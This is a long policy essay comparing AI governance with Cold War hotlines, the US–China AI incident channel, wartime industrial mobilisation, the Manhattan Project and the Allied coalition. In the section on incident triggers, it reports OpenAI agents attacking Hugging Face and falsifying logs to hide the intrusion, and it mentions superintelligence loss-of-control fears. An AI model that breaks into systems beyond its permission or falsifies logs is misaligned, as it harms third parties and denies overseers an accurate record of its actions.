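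In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than building an international system. The two tasks overlap, because a government that has no record of its own companies' chips or large training runs cannot declare them to anyone else. Domestic rules would create that record even if no treaty followed.

Panda and McKeon also recommend doing the technical work before leaders are ready to sign, and they propose an exchange between verification experts. The Cold War has a good example of what this can achieve. In 1974 Washington and Moscow signed a treaty to limit the size of underground nuclear tests, but the United States did not ratify it, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists install instruments at its test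 site and measure an explosion there. The two governments then agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

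## Hotlines, notifications and the US–China talks

Rivals that cannot agree on limits or inspections may still agree to talk when something goes wrong. Diplomats use the term "confidence-building measures" for voluntary steps such as hotlines and advance notice of military exercises. These reduce misunderstanding without limiting what either side can build. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963, and in September 2026 the United States and China announced a similar channel for AI.

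### The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged messages through embassies and commercial telegraph offices. Washington needed about twelve hours to receive and decode Khrushchev's letter of 26 October 1962, which proposed a way to end the crisis. A second, harsher message arrived before Kennedy had replied. Moscow broadcast its acceptance of a settlement by radio because a telegram would have taken too long.

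The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct line and opened it on 30 August. It was a teleprinter link, not a telephone, and ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated. Writing gave leaders time to think and lowered the risk of a hasty or mistranslated remark. Operators sent test messages every hour to check that the line worked and that someone was at the other end.

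The hotline's first serious use came in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and President Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards it. Soviet commanders could have thought the United States was entering the war. Johnson explained the flights over the hotline, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, passed this on to Egypt. Nobody knows what Moscow would have done without the message, but it reached the right person in time and concerned flights that the Soviet navy could observe for itself.

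The hotline also carried threats and falsehoods. Two days after the Liberty exchange, Kosygin used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting. In December 1979, President Carter used the hotline to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the Soviet troops, although they had just killed its leader.

### Rules for ships at sea

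In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, cut across each other's bows and pointed their guns at one another, while aircraft flew low over the decks. In May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with two Soviet warships on successive days. A captain who mistook harassment for an attack could have started a battle that neither government wanted.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 required captains to keep a safe distance from ships they were watching, signal their intentions and refrain from simulated attacks. Each navy gave a few days' notice of exercises that might endanger others. Complaints went through naval attachés, and officers from both sides met every year to review them. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or where they could sail.

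Dangerous encounters became less common after the agreement. Its hardest test came in October 1973, when another Arab–Israeli war brought well over a hundred American and Soviet naval vessels into the Mediterranean, and the fleets avoided a clash. Relations had also improved by 1972, so the agreement may not be the only cause. But the annual meetings continued through the early 1980s, when relations were much worse, which suggests that both navies found them useful.

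The agreement could do little about deliberate confrontation. In February 1988 two Soviet ships intentionally bumped American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow disputed the American ships' right to be there.

### From nuclear weapons to an AI channel

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not define human control or provide any way to check it. The commitment required little of either government, since neither had said it wanted to let a machine make that decision. But it put in writing a principle shared by two countries that had agreed on very little about nuclear weapons.

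The next step came out of economic talks between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September 2026. American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI-related security incidents, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). Trump and Xi endorsed the idea at the White House later that month, and agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

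*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical texts. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and promised it "in November". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American title does not limit the talks to systems far beyond human ability. According to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term SI, though the Chinese text kept "AI".

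The leaders were further apart. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Taken literally, Trump's position would rule out any new limits, whereas Xi's would allow them without committing China to any.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported a statement by China's Commerce Ministry that the first AI dialogue had taken place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. It was the first only under that mechanism, since American and Chinese diplomats had met about AI in Geneva in May 2024. Using the trade talks helps because they take place regularly and have the backing of senior leaders. But a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt the AI talks too, and neither Bessent nor He runs the military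 or intelligence agencies that would handle a serious incident.

### What the November meetings produced

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement is much broader than the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But it is much less firm, because no written statement released after the meeting included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

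In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry said that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The account mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same article raises the question of whether human control would require a commander to confirm each strike or only to approve the whole operation. Armies already use AI to pick out targets faster than people can, so if approving the operation were enough, they could continue much as they do now.

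It is unclear whether the separate AI dialogue took place by the end of November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported a 10 November speech in which Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave 27 November as the date of the next round. Caixin's column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, also treated the round as still to come. The known result of the Shenzhen meeting is therefore an oral understanding about military decisions. The governments have not published a definition of an incident or said which offices would run the channel.

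### Why this is not arms control

Lonergan argues for judging these steps as confidence-building measures. The dialogue and the channel could make each government less opaque to the other and lower the risk that an accident escalates. They would not restrain AI development in either country or change the balance of AI power between them, and they include no means of verification or enforcement. Arms control would need at least some of these features.

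This seems right, and it also explains why agreement was possible. Bessent could say in the same interview that American laboratories must stay ahead and that human control of military operations had "nothing to do with competition". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. A treaty limiting AI would have forced the two governments to settle their competition over AI first.

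Lonergan adds that Beijing sees AI as a danger to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. That gives China a second reason to want control over AI, but it may also make officials reluctant to report failures that embarrass the party.

### What would count as an incident

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised event that might detonate a nuclear weapon. They also agreed to report unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. Officers could apply both rules without much argument because the rules covered concrete events, such as a missing weapon.

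Experts disagree about what would trigger a notification about AI. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Triolo's trigger would catch problems early but might produce so many reports that nobody read them, whereas Chan's would usually produce a report only after the damage had happened.

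The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 would have met Triolo's test if the victim had been Chinese. It would probably have failed Chan's, since nobody lost electricity or medical care. It would still alarm a foreign government, because nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a similar intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

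Chinese officials appear to be thinking about the same problem. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people close to the negotiations and described three topics for the November talks. The first was a shared grading of risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control. The second was notification, covering which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a government that fails to report. The third was involving more countries. Penalties for failing to report would go beyond a voluntary measure, and the US government has not publicly endorsed them.

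### Who would know, and how soon

The American and Soviet militaries owned the ships and missiles their agreements covered, but private companies own the leading AI systems. A government can therefore pass on only what a company has noticed and then chosen or been required to disclose. Triolo says the United States and China would each first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, as well as technical staff to assess the reports.

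The United States has little of this at the federal level. Ferguson (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that the government's AI testing centre has a budget of just $10 million, and that a presidential order of June 2026 only asks companies to submit powerful models for review before release. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but the reports go to a state emergency office and may arrive up to 15 days after the company discovers the problem. Since late 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. The Chinese government might therefore hear about an intrusion sooner than the US government would, though China's rules do not require it to tell anyone else.

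A company may also not know that its AI agents are responsible for an attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the Hugging Face attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. During the week in between, even an honest American official would have had nothing to report over a hotline.

The delay matters because the timing of a message affects how much the other side believes it. Suppose, with arbitrary numbers, that Beijing sees a 20% chance that an intrusion by an American AI system was deliberate. If Beijing complains and Washington denies responsibility, Beijing learns nothing, since an attacker would deny it too. A warning that arrives before Beijing has noticed anything is more informative. If an innocent government would send one 60% of the time and an attacker only 10%, a warning lowers the chance that the intrusion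 was deliberate to 4%, and the absence of one raises it to 36%. Setting up a channel can therefore make a government that doesn't yet know about an intrusion look guilty, unless both sides accept that companies will sometimes find out late.

Public ownership would not solve the problem of concealment. The Soviet state owned the Chernobyl nuclear power station, yet it said nothing publicly about the explosion of 26 April 1986 until workers at a Swedish plant had detected the fallout two days later. Within months, governments agreed on a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Sweden had found evidence of the accident on its own because radioactive dust reached it, but the victim of an intrusion by an AI system may see only a hacker it cannot identify.

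### Whether Beijing would answer

China's record with crisis lines is poor, especially when it believes it has been wronged. A direct line between the two presidents opened in 1998, but after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Clinton for about a week. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach anyone senior in Beijing. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

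Beijing also suspends channels to express displeasure. It halted several military talks in August 2022 because the Speaker of the US House of Representatives had visited Taiwan, and agreed to restore them more than a year later. Some Chinese strategists argue that reliable crisis lines would make American forces bolder near China's coast by reducing the danger to them. The two countries have had rules for encounters at sea and in the air since 2014. Yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade.

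Other cases are encouraging. China's top general took calls in October 2020 and January 2021 from his American counterpart, who wanted to reassure Beijing that the United States was not about to attack. In September 2024, China gave the United States advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific. But Beijing had chosen to carry out the missile test, and neither call required it to admit anything.

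An AI incident would often be more like the failures. If an American system broke into a Chinese network, Chinese leaders might want to agree on a response before speaking to anyone. If a Chinese system caused the incident, answering might mean admitting fault. Washington should therefore not design the channel around a telephone call between leaders. A written notice between technical offices that regularly test the connection would be useful even if the reply took days. Days would be far too long for a suspected attack on nuclear command systems, however, and Sisson says a report of one should reach both leaders quickly.

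### A détente based on arms control

In a June 2026 working paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson calls for much more than a hotline. He describes two barely controlled AI races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. He wants a rapid transition to a new détente, a deliberate easing of rivalry, based on AI arms control. He expects the companies would have less reason to compete so ruthlessly if the contest between governments put less pressure on them.

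Ferguson mainly fears a deliberate move by China. Anthropic's Mythos model found serious flaws in widely used software, some decades old, and he expected China to lack anything comparable for at least six months. He likens this to the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Xi might act before the gap widens unless he trusts the United States to show restraint. Ferguson thinks Taiwan is the obvious target because of TSMC's chip factories. China might not need to invade, since it could begin by claiming the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports and dare Washington to resist.

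A hotline would do little to reduce that danger, because Beijing would understand the situation and act anyway. If Ferguson is right about the motive, only an agreement that limits the American lead, or reassures China about how the United States would use it, would address it. But his analogy also weakens the case for his remedy, since the superpowers did not limit their nuclear weapons until long after the American monopoly had ended. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US–China relations allow.

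During the Cold War, modest agreements did not always delay larger ones. The partial test ban followed the hotline agreement by less than two months, and in 1972 the two governments signed the naval agreement and the first limits on long-range missiles within a day of each other. But in both cases, leaders were negotiating the limits at the same time as the smaller agreements. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". The United States and China could have a working incident channel for years without getting any closer to limiting the systems that cause the incidents.

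## Wartime industrial mobilisation and national AI projects

Deterrence, inspections and hotlines depend on how a rival responds, but a government can mobilise its own industry without anyone else's consent. That appeals to people who think AI is too important to leave to companies. Their usual model is the American war effort of 1941 to 1945. Proposals for AI tend to be named after the Manhattan Project, but some of the powers they would give the government come from the wider war economy, which worked very differently.

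### How American industry changed over

In 1941 American car makers were having one of their best years, and few wanted to give up customers for military orders. A company that converted early would lose sales to competitors that kept making cars, and a new tank factory might be worthless after the war. The War Production Board, under the former Sears executive Donald Nelson, removed the fear of losing sales by ordering every firm in an industry to stop civilian production on the same date. After cars, it halted production of refrigerators, vacuum cleaners and most typewriters. Rock-Ola, a jukebox company, switched to making rifles.

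Government contracts removed much of the remaining risk for companies. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the government repaid the cost of the work and added a fee agreed in advance. If a company agreed to a $500,000 fee for work expected to cost $10 million, and the work cost $15 million, it received $15.5 million. The company could hardly lose money, and it had little reason to keep costs down. The government also paid for most of the new war plants and leased them to the companies that ran them. From 1942, it could take back profits it judged excessive.

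Scarce materials caused more trouble. At first, officials gave each military order a priority rating, and suppliers had to fill the highest-rated orders first. This works only while few orders have the top rating, and the armed services soon gave it to so many that it no longer guaranteed supplies. HistoryNet describes how procurement agencies signed contracts for far more than manufacturers could make with the materials available, while manufacturers overstated their needs to get a larger share. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, compared the result to "hungry dogs quarreling over a very inadequate bone". In May 1942 General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supplies, proposed giving the military control over materials, but Nelson refused.

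The War Production Board eventually adopted the Controlled Materials Plan, announced in November 1942 and fully in force by July 1943. Every quarter, the board estimated the supply of steel, copper and aluminium and divided it among the Army, the Navy and other claimants, which then divided their shares among their contractors. An agency that wanted more tanks had to give up something else. But munitions output peaked in late 1943, a few months after the plan took full effect, so most of the expansion had other causes.

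### The 1942 dispute over targets

In January 1942 Roosevelt called for 60,000 aircraft that year and 125,000 the next, and the armed services added large demands of their own. Robert Nathan, who chaired the War Production Board's Planning Committee, asked Simon Kuznets, an economist who had helped develop the modern measurement of national income, whether the economy could meet these demands. The committee's minutes list Kuznets as head of its Program Analysis and Research Section.

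Kuznets estimated what the economy could produce, subtracted what civilians needed, and compared the remainder with the military programme. He also checked whether there were enough workers and materials for it. By autumn the programme for 1943 came to about $93 billion, but the board's economists thought about $75 billion was possible. Aiming too high would have reduced useful output, because half-built factories would have used steel that working factories needed. The Army might also have had plenty of tanks but too few ships to carry them.

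The dispute also affected strategy. A Hoover Institution review of Jim Lacey's *Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a history of the dispute, explains that the production targets affected whether the Allies could invade Europe in 1943. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, believed they could, as did Somervell, who scorned Kuznets's study. Marshall later changed his mind very reluctantly. In November the Joint Chiefs of Staff cut the 1943 programme by about 14%, to about $80 billion. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) also links the dispute to a key decision on the size of the armed forces.

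### How the Manhattan Project worked

According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the atomic bomb came six and a half years after the discovery of fission. For about three of those years, the American government gave the work only minor support, spending $15 million in all. In the last three, it spent more than a hundred times as much. Ord dates the change to September 1942, when the Army put General Leslie Groves in charge and the project received a very high priority for materials.

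The Army was the Manhattan Project's only customer, and companies and universities did most of the work under contract. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, for a fee of one dollar. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, took about 60% of the money, Hanford 20%, and all the scientific work only 8%. Roughly two-thirds of total spending went on construction. At its peak in June 1944, the project employed about 125,000 people, or one American worker in 500.

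Groves's scientists did not know which approach would succeed, so they developed uranium and plutonium bombs at the same time and tried several ways of enriching uranium. They also made some expensive misjudgements. A 1941 British report had estimated that a plant able to make ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than 40 times that. The project also gave up on centrifuges, which small teams got working after the war and which proved about 50 times as efficient as the other methods.

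Most Manhattan Project workers did not know what they were making. Groves kept teams from learning about each other's work, and the administration hid the money in the military budget, so very few members of Congress knew what it was for. Harry Truman learned the details only after becoming president in April 1945. Roosevelt kept decisions about the bomb's use to a small political committee, and his science adviser, Vannevar Bush, told the scientists not to discuss policy. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb before telling Japan the terms of surrender and giving it a chance to accept them, but the petition never reached him.

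### Three proposals for AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in Situational Awareness (2024) that the American government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He expected companies to stay involved, perhaps in a role like that of defence contractors, but under government direction and far tighter security. He argued that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other military, even a nuclear-armed one, so the United States and its allies had to develop it first. As of late 2026, private companies still own the leading American systems.

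In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners voted to approve. For this program, the commission asked Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority for defence orders. Reuters noted that the commission gave no specific investment strategy (Tong, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*).

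A DX rating descends from the wartime priorities and could fail in the same way. "Items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" might include chips, transformers, generators and cooling equipment for hundreds of sites. AI companies already buy most of the best AI chips, so if all of them had the rating, a chip maker still would not know which one to supply first. The rating would have more effect on transformers and generators, where it could put data centres ahead of ordinary power companies. The federal government also had little interest in directing the industry. Axios (2025) reported that neither Congress nor the Trump administration intended to regulate AI much, although both parties wanted to outcompete China.

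The Genesis Mission of November 2025 came closest in name to the commission's recommendation, but it applies AI to science and does not aim to build artificial general intelligence. Trump's order, as printed in the Federal Register, directed the Department of Energy to combine government supercomputers, scientific data and AI agents into one research platform. The department had to identify at least 20 scientific problems for the platform, in fields such as fusion and biotechnology, and try to demonstrate it on one of them within 270 days. The mission's director, Darío Gil, wants to double the productivity of American research within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

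The department demonstrated the platform on 22 July 2026, after 240 days, although FedScoop (2026) mentions several delays and false starts. By October the department had selected 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Twelve of the larger ones shared $159 million, or about $13 million each (ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026)).

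Funding has been the main difficulty. The order made much of the work "subject to available appropriations". Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate draft offered about $468 million for Genesis-related work. Zhang also mentions reports that Gil's office was diverting other research money to Genesis, which Gil disputes.

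Companies have been more generous. In July the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners, and by November FedScoop put industry's total at $2.5 billion, much of it in computing time and access to AI models. Companies are lending their equipment to the government under Genesis, the reverse of the Second World War arrangement in which the government built factories for companies to use.

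### One buyer, a clear product and a deadline

In 1945, the Army was the only buyer for atomic bombs, so it could decide what the contractors built, who learned about it and when to stop. AI companies, by contrast, compete for millions of customers. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as partners in Genesis. These companies have not merged their research on advanced models, and the agreements do not require them to stop competing.

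The US government could force American AI companies into one project. That would end the race between them and let one authority decide how much to spend on safety. But competing companies also try different approaches, as General Leslie Groves's teams did in the Manhattan Project, and a single project would have to keep several going deliberately. Groves had almost unlimited money and still missed the best way to enrich uranium.

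The Manhattan Project's managers could also define their product. They needed a bomb that a B-29 could carry, and one test in the New Mexico desert showed that it worked. The commission defined artificial general intelligence as AI that is "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Those are two standards, and a programme could meet the lower one years before the higher. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that Gil and the directors of two national laboratories avoided defining success for Genesis by a single breakthrough. That is reasonable for a scientific programme, but it weakens the comparison with the bomb.

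The wartime deadline came partly from a mistaken belief that Germany was racing to build a bomb. *Are you really in a race?* points out that Germany decided against a bomb project on the American scale in 1942, the year the United States began one. Ord finds it surprising that the British and Americans did so little spying on the German programme, since fear of it was a main reason for their own. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found strong evidence that Germany had no bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos for that reason, but the project continued.

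Better intelligence might not have prevented the project, since Germany could have changed its mind, but it would at least have told American leaders how much time they had. How much time leaders have also matters for AI. Chinese companies are competing, but this does not show that their government has started a race to superintelligence, given the doubts about language models that Delaney reports from China.

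### Shares of national output

Ord puts the total cost of the atomic bomb at $1.83 billion, with 51% of it, or about $0.93 billion, falling in 1944. American gross domestic product (GDP) was about $224 billion that year, so the project's cost peaked at about 0.4% of GDP.

For AI, the nearest large figure is capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Tom's Hardware, using figures the Financial Times compiled after the first quarter of 2026, put this spending at $410 billion in 2025 and the companies' plans for 2026 at about $725 billion. The table divides these sums by American GDP of roughly $31 trillion in 2025 and $32 trillion in 2026. For Genesis, it adds industry's $2.5 billion to the $5 billion that FedScoop says federal agencies have committed, and treats the total as if it were all spent in one year.

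| Spending | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1944 | $0.93 billion | 0.4% |
| Four technology companies, 2025 | $410 billion | 1.3% |
| Four technology companies, 2026 plans | $725 billion | 2.3% |
| Genesis Mission, all commitments | $7.5 billion | 0.02% |
| Genesis Mission, Senate draft for 2027 | $0.47 billion | 0.0015% |

By this measure, the four companies' planned spending for 2026 is five to six times the Manhattan Project's peak share. The comparison is rough because the companies' figures include warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and some spending in other countries, but leave out salaries and all spending by other AI companies. Even if only half of the 2026 total were for AI in the United States, that half would be nearly three times the Manhattan Project's peak share. All the commitments to Genesis together come to about a seventeenth of that share.

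The United States is already making a larger effort on AI than it made on the atomic bomb, and it is doing so with private money. This weakens the case for a national project as a way to raise funds. A government might still want one to control who uses the technology, prevent its theft or overcome shortages of electricity and equipment. Aschenbrenner expected industrial capacity, especially electricity, to limit the largest projects. He imagined a single computing cluster that would need 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of average US electricity generation. Kuznets would have asked where that electricity would come from and which other users would have to do without it.

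AI spending is still small compared with the whole war economy. Ord estimates that the bomb cost about as much as nine days of American war spending. At the height of the war, military spending was roughly 40% of national output. Roosevelt could raise it that far because the country was at war, and the government rationed civilian goods to make room for it. AI companies' spending has reached about 2% of national output, mainly because they have promised investors a profit.

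### What secrecy protected

Aschenbrenner and Ord agree that AI companies are vulnerable to spies. Aschenbrenner proposes strict security at the companies so that the United States can keep its lead. Ord expects any such lead to be short, and estimates that key ideas would leak within about two months to two years of a breakthrough.

Some secrets reached the Soviet Union before American scientists could use them. A summary of the British report of July 1941 reached Moscow in September. American scientists saw the report's results at about the same time, or perhaps slightly later, because the official in charge of the American programme had filed his copy away without showing it to them. By October 1945, three months after the first test, the physicist Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviet Union a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

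Yet the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until August 1949. It had to find uranium, build reactors and separate plutonium, which was slow even though it knew the design. Historians often estimate that spying saved it one or two years. On that estimate, spying cut the American lead from five or six years to four, a reduction of between a fifth and a third. Most of the lead came from factories the Soviet Union had not yet built.

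For AI, advanced chips take the place of those factories. A country that stole a better algorithm but had few chips would still be behind. Ord's conclusion that rivals would be "only just behind" fits a rival with plenty of compute, but it is too strong for one with much less. A thief could also take the weights of a finished model, which would save the rival from having to train it, whereas Fuchs could pass on only drawings of a bomb. A government that wanted to keep its lead would therefore gain more from protecting the weights than from hiding every research idea.

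Secrecy clearly helped in one case. German scientists mismeasured how well graphite would work in a reactor and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Szilard had persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish Fermi's results on graphite, and the Germans never discovered their mistake. The Americans did tell their British allies, who had made the same mistake. Secrecy helped only because the Germans had made an error that publication might have corrected.

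The Manhattan Project was difficult to hide. Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when the names of leading physicists disappeared from scientific journals. The bombing of Hiroshima then revealed that a bomb could work, which Ord considers one of the most important secrets. AI companies similarly reveal what is possible whenever they release a model, since customers and competitors can see what it does. A secret government project could avoid this by not releasing its models, but the companies that fund today's research need to sell theirs.

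### Whether a lead buys time for safety

A national project would hinder international coordination if its main effect was to speed up one country's AI development. Rivals would have less time to negotiate and more reason to start their own projects. The Soviet Union expanded its bomb programme in 1942, after learning of work abroad, and again after Hiroshima. A project that hid its sites and staff would also be hard to inspect, and a rival that could not inspect it might try to sabotage it.

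Aschenbrenner replies that only a country with a secure lead has time to be careful. He thinks researchers may need to stop for six months to make a new system safe. A country two months ahead would end that pause four months behind, while a country two years ahead would still lead by 18 months. He thinks an early treaty is fanciful, because a few months' advantage might be decisive and each side would be tempted to cheat. Once the United States was clearly going to win, he argues, it could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for limits on dangerous AI.

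The arithmetic is correct but incomplete, and a tight race does discourage pauses. But mobilisation can shorten the time that a lead provides. If a country leads by two years of progress at the current pace, and both sides then double their speed, the rival will make that much progress in one year. Safety work would also have to speed up to keep the country as safe as before. A national project lengthens the lead only if it speeds up its own side much more than its rivals, or slows them down.

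A lead also helps only if the government chooses to use it. The Manhattan Project's record on this is mixed. In 1942 its physicists investigated whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and their calculations convinced them that it would not. They believed they were racing Germany at the time, so competition does not always prevent safety work. But a few physicists' calculations delayed the project far less than a six-month pause would have.

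There was much less caution at the end of the Manhattan Project. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the scientists worked hard to have a bomb ready by July. According to Szilard, James Byrnes, soon to become Secretary of State, told him that Congress would want to know what it had got for the $2 billion spent. Ord calls this a terrible reason to use the bomb. A government that had spent hundreds of billions on an AI project would face the same question, from many more people if the spending was public.

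The years after 1945 are the closest test of Aschenbrenner's plan, because the United States had a four-year nuclear monopoly. During those years the Baruch Plan failed and the American arsenal grew from a handful of weapons to more than 150. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind in AI, a much smaller gap than the Soviet Union faced. Aschenbrenner could answer that Stalin expected to catch up, whereas a country facing superintelligence would know that it could not. But such a country might also attack while it still could, a danger he acknowledges.

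He presents the nuclear non-proliferation regime, backed by American power, as proof that a country can take the lead first and set rules afterwards. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty came long after the American monopoly had ended. By then the United States and the Soviet Union together led everyone else, so the treaty is better evidence for a joint lead by the United States and China than for an American one.

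Governments can use mobilisation powers to slow an industry as well as speed it up. The War Production Board halted car production while it accelerated arms production, and it tracked scarce metals across the economy. A government with similar powers over AI could record the country's chips, decide which projects received them and order all its companies to slow down on the same day, so that none lost out by complying. It could then make a definite offer in international negotiations. None of the three proposals asked for powers to slow AI down, and a government that had taken control of the industry to win an AI race would probably be reluctant to slow it.

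## The wartime alliance as a model for facing a common threat

A government can mobilise its own industry alone, but slowing advanced AI everywhere would require cooperation among several governments that distrust one another. The World War II alliance against Germany is the best-known case of rivals working together at great sacrifice. *The Coalition* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies this example to AI. MIRI wants an international agreement to halt the development of more capable AI until governments judge it safe to resume. It expects the United States and China to lead the agreement, and the essay tries to explain why they would.

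### The case for a coalition

The essay lists seven coalitions whose members had been rivals or enemies. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together, and Spain and Venice joined against the Ottoman Empire in 1571. The Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan, and the United States and Iran both fought the Islamic State in Iraq. Its main example is the Second World War. Churchill had opposed communism all his life, but when Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 he told the British that "the Russian danger is therefore our danger". MIRI argues that governments which took superintelligence as seriously as the Allies took the Nazis would also set aside their grievances.

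MIRI considers the wartime alliance a better overall analogy than nuclear non-proliferation, which keeps a dangerous technology from spreading to new owners but lets existing owners keep it. The halt MIRI proposes would stop everyone, including superpowers and large companies, from building superintelligence. It would also stop the research leading to it, so anyone who cheated would have to conduct years of research in secret as well as the final training run. MIRI would still borrow many non-proliferation tools, such as export controls and chip monitoring.

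According to the essay, coalitions defeat threats instead of deterring them. In a future MIRI finds plausible, either the United States or China is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. Some companies and other states oppose a halt, and a few of them expect superintelligence to bring unlimited wealth and power. Threats would not deter people who expect a prize that large, so the coalition would have to make it impossible for anyone to build superintelligence by unsafe methods.

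This is a good argument against relying on deterrence by punishment, because anyone who expects to control a superintelligence also expects to escape punishment. But MIRI overstates the contrast with deterrence. Its agreement uses the threat of enforcement to gain compliance, and a coalition that could reliably stop any project would be practising deterrence by denial.

### How the alliance formed

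The Soviet Union entered the war after Germany attacked it, and the United States after Japan attacked it. Britain declared war in 1939 without being attacked, but only after Germany had invaded Poland, which Britain had promised to defend.

Britain, France and the Soviet Union had already tried to form an alliance in the summer of 1939, when they discussed a pact against Germany, which all three considered dangerous. The talks stalled in August, partly because Poland would not let Soviet troops cross its territory. Stalin also suspected that the British and French wanted him to do most of the fighting, and on 23 August he signed his pact with Hitler instead.

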